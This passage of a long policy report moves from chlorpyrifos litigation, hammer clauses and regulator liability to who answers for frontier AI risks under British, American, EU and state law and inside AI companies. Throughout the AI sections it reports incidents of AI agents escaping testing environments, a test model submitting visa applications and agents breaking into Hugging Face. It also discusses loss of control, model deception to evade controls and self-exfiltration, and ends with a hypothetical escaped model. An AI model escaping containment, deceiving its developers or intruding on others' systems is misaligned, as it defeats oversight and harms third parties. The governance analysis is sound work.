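| April 2021 | The court orders the EPA to revoke the tolerances or change them to levels it can show to be safe |
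| August 2021 | The EPA revokes them all |
| November 2023 | Another appeal court cancels the revocation, because the EPA had not properly considered keeping some uses |
| December 2024 | The EPA proposes to keep the tolerances for 11 crops and revoke the rest |

The suits over delay forced the EPA to decide, but an order to decide does not control the answer, and the agency's first final answer was no. The groups got further in 2021 because the food safety law sets a standard that the agency must meet. The EPA may leave a tolerance in place only if there is a reasonable certainty that the residue will do no harm, and its own scientists had repeatedly been unable to conclude that. The British emissions cases depended on a similar difference between a duty to have a policy and a duty to reach a result.

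Human rights law can also require a government to act, but its means of enforcement are weaker. On 9 April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the KlimaSeniorinnen, a Swiss association of more than 2,000 older women who argued that heatwaves threatened their health. Switzerland had missed its 2020 emissions target and had not set a carbon budget or any other overall limit on its future emissions. The court held that the right to private and family life required the state to adopt, follow and update binding rules with a timetable for reaching net zero and interim targets. It left the choice of measures to Switzerland. In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough, and the government took a similar view that August. A committee of ministers from the member states of the Council of Europe supervises compliance but cannot set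 a Swiss carbon budget itself. In March 2025 it asked Switzerland for more evidence that it had met the ruling.

### Hammer clauses

Congress can also write into a statute what happens if an agency misses a deadline. Lawyers call this a hammer clause. The best-known example is in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984. By then, Congress no longer trusted the EPA to act on time. The agency had been slow to carry out the hazardous waste law of 1976, and its head had resigned in 1983 amid a dispute over the fund for cleaning up toxic sites.

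The amendments set deadlines for the EPA to decide how companies must treat hazardous wastes before putting them in the ground. The deadline was November 1986 for solvents and dioxins, and July 1987 for a list of wastes that California already restricted. The EPA had to divide the remaining wastes into three batches, due in August 1988, June 1989 and May 1990. If the EPA set no treatment standard for solvents or dioxins in time, the law itself banned their disposal on land. If it set none for a waste in the first two of the three later batches, companies could keep putting that waste in landfills that met certain conditions, as long as they certified that no better treatment was available. On 8 May 1990 the full ban would apply to any waste that still had no treatment standard.

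The EPA issued its rule on solvents and dioxins in November 1986. It missed the dates for some wastes in the next batches, where the milder fallback applied, but finished the remaining standards in May 1990 as the full ban was about to begin. This is the pattern one would expect if the threat of a ban pushed the agency to finish, but it is not proof, because more staff and experience may also have helped.

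The clause changes who gains from delay. If a treatment rule would cost an industry $10 million a year and a ban would cost it $100 million, then without a hammer each year of delay saves the industry $10 million, and its lawyers have good reason to ask for another study. With a hammer, the ban applies until the agency issues a rule, so each year of delay costs the industry $90 million more than the rule would. Companies then want the agency to finish and will supply the data it needs.

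With a hammer, nobody also has to go to court, wait for a judge to weigh the TRAC factors, and return to court when the agency misses the new date. The British rule that no offshore platform may run without an accepted safety case works similarly, because in both cases the activity stops if the work has not been done.

The drawback is that lawmakers have to identify the hazard in advance and choose a default they are willing to see take effect. A ban on burying untreated waste was tolerable because companies could treat or store the waste. If the default would close hospitals or cut off electricity, everyone would expect Congress to postpone the date, and the threat would stop working. A default can also be the wrong policy, since it applies even when the agency had a good reason to be late.

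### Objections to suing regulators

Critics fear that liability will make regulators defensive. Victims of a dangerous product can sue the agency that approved it, but people who would have benefited from a product the agency refused seldom know it. Damages for inaction would push officials further towards refusing products and documenting their decisions to protect themselves.

The Japanese test allows for this, since it condemns only extremely unreasonable inaction. A minister who weighs the evidence and makes an ordinary mistake does not fail it. The state also pays the damages, usually long after the officials concerned have retired, which should reassure officials. But these facts also make liability a weaker deterrent. An official in 1959 had little reason to fear a judgment in 2004. After Fukushima, Japan created an independent nuclear regulator and clearer powers to order changes,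 but it did so in 2012, ten years before the Supreme Court ruled on the state's liability.

The stronger reason for damages is that they compensate people who have nobody else to sue, as in Sennan. A government could compensate them without a finding of fault. Justice Kanno, who agreed with the Fukushima majority, thought the state should bear the greatest share of the burden because nuclear power was national policy. The state had already given TEPCO about ¥10 trillion to help it compensate victims. But payment without a finding of fault does not establish which official body should have acted.

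Another objection is that judges end up choosing an agency's priorities. An agency with a fixed budget can speed up one decision only by slowing down others, and those who sue tend to be the ones who can afford lawyers. In 1991 the appeal court in Washington, DC, refused to order the FDA to speed up its review of a drug company's applications, although the agency had missed its statutory deadline. The court reasoned that the order would only have moved the company ahead of others in the queue.

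In the chlorpyrifos case, a court waited almost eight years before setting a firm deadline, which does not look like judges taking over an agency. The worry that courts will disrupt an agency's priorities is also weaker when the agency never made a choice about the risk. Sisk argues, in the context of damages, that a judge cannot second-guess a policy decision that nobody made. The park staff who left the goat alone had not chosen to spend their time on something more important. A court could excuse agencies whose records show that they considered the risk and had a reason to leave it. That would protect real choices, but it would also encourage agencies to produce such records even when they had given the risk little thought.

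The most important objection for unclaimed risks is that an agency may avoid powers that people could sue it for not using. It can tell lawmakers that it does not want the job, or interpret its existing powers narrowly. The Japanese ministry did the latter when it claimed that it could not order changes to a nuclear plant's basic design, though fear of lawsuits may not have been the reason. The Minamata ruling might encourage such caution, because the prefecture lost for failing to use a regulation that was mainly about fish.

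Agencies have less to gain from reading their powers narrowly if they know courts will review their refusals to act as well as their delays. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA refused in 2003, partly because it said it lacked the authority. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the agency did have the authority and could refuse only for reasons the statute allowed. But courts can only interpret powers that exist. If the legislature gave the power to no agency, there is no refusal to review, even when that happened because an agency lobbied against receiving it.

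### The four parts in court

Courts seldom directly impose a duty to monitor, but the Japanese ruling on construction asbestos comes close. Under it, a ministry can be liable for what it would have found by measuring the dust, so failing to look is no longer a defence, as it was for British bankers before 2016. Under American law, officials have no comparable reason to look unless a rule requires the check, as one did for the vaccine data in the Berkovitz case.

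What a regulator must do, and when, depends on the remedy. Japanese courts find that a regulator had a duty to act years after the event, and other officials have to guess what the judgment means for the risks they face. An American court order requires the agency to decide by a set date. A hammer clause goes furthest, because it imposes a default response to the risk if the agency does nothing.

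None of these remedies gives a regulator the means to act. A court can order a regulator to make a decision on a pesticide, but it does not fund the toxicologists who do the assessment. The Fukushima dispute over the minister's powers also shows how much a regulator's authority depends on the wording of statutes that lawmakers wrote for other purposes.

Litigation's greatest strength is making somebody answer for failure, which the other designs do poorly. In the Minamata judgment, the court identified opportunities that two ministries had missed and dated the state's fault to within a month, which no annual report or departmental risk register has done. But the defendant was the state as a whole, so no official had to explain in 2004 why the trade ministry had preferred a verbal request to an order. Few of the people who made that choice can still have been in government by then.

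## Which public bodies answer for frontier AI risks

A court can fault a regulator for inaction only if a law has given that regulator the power to act. The European Union has passed such a law for the most capable AI models, and the powers it grants came into force in August 2026. Britain and the United States rely mainly on bodies that a prime minister or president created and can reorganise, and both countries rearranged those bodies in the second half of 2026.

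### Britain's second register

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next national risk register would include scenarios of AI systems escaping human control. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the government's Chronic Risks Analysis covered it (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Loss of control itself was in a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Jarvis promised only to keep the national register under review. The next edition, published in July, still left the effects of AI to the Chronic Risks Analysis.

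The classification affects how the country prepares, because departments and local planners rehearse for the scenarios in the national register. Some effects of AI, such as a gradual loss of office jobs, are slow enough to treat as chronic. But if an AI system were spreading between computer networks against its developer's wishes, officials would have only hours to respond. Misuse of AI is easier to fit into the register, which has long covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, whatever tools the attackers use.

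An MP asked the science department what mechanisms coordinated preparations across government for loss of control of AI. According to Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the department, answered on 5 March by pointing to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Institute was studying whether models could develop the ability to evade human control and how readily they act against their developers' intentions. It was also distributing up to £27 million for research on preventing such behaviour. Narayan said the government would legislate where the evidence showed serious gaps.

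He did not name a committee, a plan or an official. Research may be the most useful thing for a government to fund while the danger is poorly understood, but the MP had asked about preparations. Either there were few to describe, or ministers preferred not to describe them. The Cabinet Office steps in when an emergency has no clear lead, so loss of control had a default owner once it became an emergency, but no obvious one beforehand.

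### The science department disappears

On 22 July 2026, eight days after the new register came out, the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* set out how the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was dividing up the science department. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute. Science moved to an enlarged business department, and online safety moved to the culture department. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce and the post of prime ministerial adviser on AI, in a new office serving him and the Cabinet. The taskforce is to drive the government's AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth".

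The government's announcement does not mention the AI risk register, and no public record seems to show who keeps it now. The Cabinet Office is the most likely holder, since it received the rest of the work on AI. Five months after Jarvis cited the register as the place where government dealt with loss of control, the department he named as its keeper no longer existed.

In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up of the science department a mistake. She argued that the department could consider AI together with other new technologies and the government's digital services. The new AI minister is split between two departments, and neither runs those digital services. She admitted that the science department had struggled at first to influence the rest of government, but thought it was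 becoming more effective. She urged Burnham to demand clearer responsibilities.

Parliament had also organised its scrutiny around the old department. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office* (2026) records that the committee's chair wrote about the changes on 3 August. The letter had to go to three departments.

The reorganisation could improve risk planning. The Cabinet Office already runs the national risk register and coordinates emergency planning, so its officials could now write a loss-of-control scenario without first persuading another ministry. But its emergency planning teams have lost staff to other priorities before, including Brexit. The Cabinet Office must now also promote the use of AI while housing the body that tests AI for danger. Lord Cullen criticised a similar combination in the Department of Energy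 after Piper Alpha.

Britain is strongest on watching, one of the four parts of ownership, because the Institute's own staff can test models. But nobody has a published duty to act on their findings. Britain has no law specific to frontier AI, so the Institute depends on companies' cooperation to see unreleased models, and ministers have no dedicated power to stop a release. Ministers answer to Parliament for AI policy in general, but MPs don't know which official would have to explain a failure to prepare for loss of control.

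### The American order of June 2026

American policy changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in government, describes how the government then divided up work on AI security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement. His department had done very little on AI policy before, but President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave it a leading role.

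The order, which is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a review in four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the military's electronic intelligence service, and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified test of what models can do in cyberattack and defence.
2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
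3. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer work together to choose those partners, which might include companies that run critical infrastructure.

Companies take part voluntarily. The order rules out using this process to require a licence or any other permission before a developer releases a model. It requires the NSA's director to classify the model, but does not instruct the director to delay or restrict a dangerous one, or tell anyone else what to do about it. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a lawsuit like the ones over the insecticide chlorpyrifos could not rely on it.

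The order does impose firm duties to protect computer systems. It gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives that speed up the defence of civilian government networks, and the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and infrastructure operators find software flaws and get them fixed. The government announced a group for this purpose in July, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Officials must therefore help defenders repair the weaknesses that AI finds, but the order does not require them to do anything about the model that found them.

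It is less clear who reviews models in practice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, already had voluntary agreements with the leading developers and a mandate to test for dangerous abilities in biology as well as cyberattacks. The order gave CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role, and Horizon called CAISI's future an open question. Yet *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the Commerce Department was managing voluntary reviews and had completed them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One agency therefore had the formal power to classify models while another was reviewing them. IFP, a Washington think tank, has urged the White House to set clear roles for each agency, and Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

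In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA's director has too much authority, because the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. She proposes that independent, government-funded research centres assess the evaluations and that agencies make the final decision. British ministers refused to let the new construction regulator test and certify products for a similar reason.

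The American agencies are also short of staff. Horizon reported that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce in a year and was on its third acting director. The shortage may be worse in biology, which the order's tests do not cover. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the White House relied on a small, changing group for its biosecurity work. Three experts said the group had included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. A White House official replied that the administration was strengthening an inherited policy it considered inadequate.

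### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump named four officials to lead a task force on AI. He called it the Super Intelligence Force, because an executive order five days earlier had told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The four leaders have these roles:

| Leader | Main job | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of national intelligence | Runs a working group on the accord that AI companies signed in September, with the national cyber director |
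| Emil Michael | Technology chief at the Defense Department | Builds a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and similar incidents |
| Scott Kupor | Head of the federal personnel office | Gathers the views of energy, manufacturing, security and financial companies |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | His agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic |

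*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the force has no statutory authority or budget. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members also include the vice president, the defence secretary and the Treasury secretary, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

The force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. If officials count from that date, by 12 February 2027 the force is supposed to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and determine what the federal government is responsible for.

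At the same meeting, the leaders decided to commission the President's science advisers to write a separate report on risk. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, listed the report's three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last comes closest to loss of control, which the June order left out.

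Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. That week the force's leaders warned AI companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but the force cannot fine anyone. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Of the four leaders, only Ferguson, who heads the FTC, runs an agency that ordinarily enforces the law against companies. The FTC deals with unfair or deceptive business practices, a category that may or may not cover a dangerous model. It opened its investigation over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments.

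In December the force agreed with six companies on dates for hiring outside auditors and taking other safety measures. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), these pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

All four leaders have a role, but none has a duty to stop or restrict a dangerous model. Kupor gave Curi the main argument for this caution, saying the worst thing the administration could do was to assume that knowledge would stand still and write rules with unintended consequences. Recent events give him some support, since a law passed in 2025 is unlikely to have made the Treasury a lead agency. A leap in AI's biological capabilities might bring in yet other bodies.

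A government can name an owner for a risk without setting fixed rules. British safety law and the Financial Policy Committee's statute both cover dangers that lawmakers did not foresee. Congress or the President could likewise make one agency responsible for monitoring and acting on the risk of losing control of AI systems, and let it choose its methods.

Kupor also suggested that the force might recommend dividing AI regulation among federal agencies. This could work for misuse and faulty products, since a bank regulator knows what happens when a lending system fails and a health regulator can judge a diagnostic tool. But a model that escapes from its developer's computers doesn't belong to any one industry. Dividing AI regulation by industry would leave loss of control unclaimed unless a particular agency also became responsible for it.

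The United States divides the duty to watch for risks among several agencies, most clearly for cyberattacks. Its duty to act covers networks and software flaws. The means to act come from scattered laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. In June, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, as Horizon noted. The force answers for failure only to the people who appointed it.

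### The European AI Office

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models and sets stricter rules for those with systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, basic rights or society. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add other models to this class. The Act's preamble mentions deliberate misuse and problems of human control. A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, lists loss of control as one of four risks that companies that follow it must always assess.

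The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, which it set up in 2024. The Office can do the following:

- demand documents and information from the company
- test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or it needs to investigate a systemic risk
- ask the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model

If a company breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores such a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the limit would be €1.5 billion. This is a much larger penalty than British or American officials can threaten under their present arrangements for frontier AI.

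Companies have had duties under these rules since 2 August 2025, though models already on sale before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules only since 2 August 2026, and four months is a short time to judge a regulator. Under a separate law on online platforms, the Commission took almost two years from opening its case against the social network X to fining it in December 2025. For now, the Office's powers are better evidence than its record of how well it could own a risk.

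The means to act are the strongest of the four parts here. The duty to watch is also fairly strong, because companies must report serious incidents and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a dangerous model. The duty to act is weaker. Under the Act, the Commission "may" test a model or ask for its withdrawal, which leaves it free to do neither. The Commission answers to the European Parliament, and EU courts can review its decisions. The courts can also rule that it unlawfully failed to act, but only if it was obliged to act, and an individual citizen would find such a case very hard to bring.

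The Act also does not apply to research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, so it may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use.

### One incident under three systems

In a hypothetical case, an unreleased model escapes its test environment and copies files from another firm's computers. The company testing the model stops it within a day. The company plans to release an improved version in three months and would rather not discuss the incident.

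In Britain, the AI Security Institute would learn of the incident if the company reported it. The Institute could then study the model with the company's permission, and the police could investigate the intrusion as a possible crime. The Cabinet Office would take charge only if the incident became an emergency.

In the United States, the company would be expected to use Michael's reporting system once it is running. The FTC could investigate, and prosecutors could look into the intrusion. The company could release the new version with or without first offering it to the government for review.

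In the European Union, the incident might fall outside the AI Act because the model was still in testing. But the company would have to assess and reduce the danger before putting the new version on the EU market, and the AI Office could demand evidence that it had. If the evidence was inadequate, the Office could ask the company to withhold or withdraw the model, and the Commission could fine it for refusing.

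Only the European system lets a public body insist on an answer before many people use the new version, and even there the Office decides whether to ask.

### What outlasts a change of leader

Burnham broke up the British department within weeks of taking office. Other ministries took over its tasks and its research institute survived, but the public no longer knew who kept the AI risk register. If a named minister had held a written duty, the government would have had to transfer it and say who received it.

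The American force is due to end in February 2027. A temporary committee can be a good way to decide who should own a risk, since its members have less reason to claim the work for themselves, but it is a poor way to own one. Loss of control will still be a danger after the force ends, and its chair will still have an intelligence service to run. The White House pandemic office was backed by an Act of Congress and still went without staff, so a force with no Act and no budget has even less protection against being left unstaffed.

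The European arrangement is the hardest to undo, because the law gives the powers to the Commission itself. A future Commission could rename the AI Office or merge it with another unit but would still have to enforce the rules. Removing that responsibility would take a new law agreed by the European Parliament and the member states' governments. When the Commission wanted to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI in November 2025, it had to ask them. The Act also partly addresses Kupor's worry about fixed rules, since the Commission can change the computing threshold as technology improves without reopening the whole law.

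Permanence does not make officials use their powers, however. Japan's trade ministry was permanent too, and at Minamata it left its legal powers unused.

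## Who answers inside AI companies

The people who can reduce a frontier model's risks fastest work for the company that built it. Safety law places the duty on whoever controls the hazard, and banking law also assigns responsibility to a named individual. Rules for AI developers mostly take the safety law approach. By December 2026, a developer could have duties under a European regulation and a Californian statute, and have made commitments to the White House, without having to tell the public which executive was responsible for its models' risks.

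### Owners and monitors in the European code

The nearest thing to a bank's responsibilities map is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It divides the management of systemic risk into four jobs, and presumes that a company has allocated them properly if it follows this pattern:

| Job | Who does it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the whole process | A committee of the board, or another independent body | Risk committee |
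| Ownership of the risk | Executives who run the work that creates it | Head of research |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run that work | Chief risk officer |
| Assurance to the board that the process is adequate | An audit function, with outside help where appropriate | Head of internal audit |

Under the code, the executive who wants to release a model answers for its dangers and manages the response to a serious incident. The Robens committee worried that if a company had to appoint a safety officer, everyone else would feel less responsible. The code avoids this by making the head of research the owner and assigning the checking to a colleague who has no product to launch.

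The code also requires companies to give the people responsible the staff, money, information and computing power they need, which most schemes for naming owners neglect. Computing power matters because testing a large model can use the same scarce chips as training the next one.

The Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that follow the code must write a safety framework that describes how they manage systemic risks and who is responsible for them. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy, but companies need to publish only a summary, and only if publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

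Unlike British regulators, who approve senior bankers, the AI Office does not approve the executives. The Act's fines, up to 3% of worldwide turnover, fall on the company. A head of research who neglected the job might lose it, but would face no personal penalty from the Commission.

The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying itself out of secure storage. It has ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, the company must also submit a final report that analyzes the causes.

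### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI. They apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 basic operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year count as "large" and have extra duties, chiefly to write, publish and follow a safety framework.

The framework has to cover catastrophic risk, which the text of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) in AGORA defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The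 law therefore requires large developers in California to plan for loss of control.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition but differ from California's law in other ways:

| | California | New York | Illinois (as the state Senate passed it) |
|---|---|---|---|
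| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
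| People the company must name | None | Three contacts for official inquiries | Three contacts for official inquiries |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

None of the laws requires a named officer to answer for the risks. California's requires a company's framework to describe "internal governance practices", which the company could do without naming anyone. The contacts required by New York's law only have to receive inquiries. A large developer there must also file a statement before operating a frontier model. If it is privately held, it must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but it doesn't have to say which executive is responsible for the risks.

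Illinois goes furthest, because it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July. In the Senate's version, the audit must assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. If the auditor found that nobody was in charge, or that the person in charge had no power, the audit report would have to describe this, and the company must publish that report with redactions. The lead auditor must sign the report, but no executive has to sign the framework.

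The penalties are small. A company with just over $500 million in annual revenue takes in more than $1 million a day. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but only large developers face the $1 million and $3 million penalties.

A large developer can also face a penalty for breaking its own framework. This gives its promises legal force, but it also rewards vague ones. A promise to consider appropriate steps is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to stop training at a measurable level of danger. Britain's adaptation law similarly makes a vague objective safer for a minister than an exact one.

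### What the states will find out

The state laws define a reportable incident more narrowly than the European code. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Otherwise, the developer must report it only if harm has come from a catastrophic risk, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. If an AI agent broke into another firm's database without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, California might not require a report, while the European code would require one within five days because the breach is serious.

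The states learn more than Europe does about models that companies keep for their own use, which the EU's Act may not cover. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. California also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. Large developers must let them report anonymously and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in them. This makes it harder for directors to claim, as British bankers did, that nobody told them.

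It is too early to judge how well the laws work, since only California's is in force. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised totals only in 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists basic choices that California has yet to settle, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check what they claim.

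The law is weaker on checking. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but doesn't empower the office to test a model or order a change. Singer and his colleagues accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined the office, which should help, and another has joined Anthropic.

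The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But a law can require companies, like public agencies, to name an owner for a risk without prescribing how to manage it.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws have in effect set a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states.

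### Promises to the White House

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. Under its four points, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, give oversight staff enough power to stop models hacking other systems, submit to independent audits, and have an independent board committee review progress.

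The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the task force that oversees it. Stan lists the deadlines:

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public its plan and dates for introducing technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
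| Adopt minimum in-house standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditor is due a month before the standards, so early audits may have little to measure a company against.

The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. He argued that the complexity of frontier models makes them very hard for outsiders to examine. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR, in remarks Duball quotes, that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

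Voluntary promises can gain legal force indirectly. If a large developer copied the accord's commitments into the framework it publishes in California, breaking them would expose it to the state's penalties. But the accord does not require this, and a cautious company lawyer would probably advise against it.

The internal safety team is the closest thing in the accord to a named owner, but its agreed task is monitoring. Whether that is enough depends on who has to act on its findings. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security for months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. If that report is right, the company already had people watching the risk but no executive who had to act on what they found.

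### What the companies had written down

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues measured how far companies had committed themselves in writing. They scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Each score comes with quotations, reasons and suggested improvements.

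Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. For example, if one company scored 75% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 0% and 50%, they would average 37.5% and 25%, but a company that matched the better score on each would average 62.5%.

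The gap between the median and this combined best was largest for governance, at 20% against 75%. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still being developed. Assigning responsibility should so be one of the easier things to improve.

The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail, and it scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. In many frameworks, it was unclear who could make or veto major decisions such as pausing development. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks, so even their monitoring duties mainly covered known ones.

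These scores measure documents, and practice may be better or worse. For example, a company might have a capable risk officer who does not appear in its framework. Scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria came from earlier work led by one of the study's co-authors at SaferAI, where all the co-authors worked. That could make the totals too harsh, but it has less effect on simple findings such as the absence of a named role.

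The scores also came out before California's law took effect and before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, so they are a baseline for judging both. The researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Companies can still do this, but Californian law now requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the European code requires a log of changes. A repeat of the study would show whether companies have also started to name people responsible for risks.

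### Whom the experts hold responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts the broader question of which groups should deal with each AI risk. They surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025, in three rounds covering 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The researchers defined responsibility by who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen.

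The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable. The researchers call this a form of moral hazard, because those best placed to reduce the risks would not suffer most from them.

The Delphi method reduces the influence of status and misunderstandings, but it can't correct for who agreed to take part, and some participants may work for organisations with an interest in the answer. The main result is still plausible, since developers control the models and governments make the rules. But it doesn't settle who owns a risk, because two groups that share the highest responsibility can each wait for the other, and "governance actors" covers bodies as different as a parliament and a technical standards committee.

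The survey also identified a risk that no company officer could own. The experts rated competitive dynamics, meaning a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, as severe as any of the 24 risks if current practices continue. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These figures summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. As with the danger between banks in 2008, every company's head of research could act reasonably given what rivals were doing, and the companies together could still move too fast.

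### Suing after an incident

When nobody has been assigned responsibility for a risk, plaintiffs can ask a court to assign it after the harm occurs. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July break-in. The state argues that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate and that the company could have foreseen the attack, the Los Angeles Times reported. This argument implies that companies have a duty to guard against what they can expect their models to do, even if nobody instructed the models to do it.

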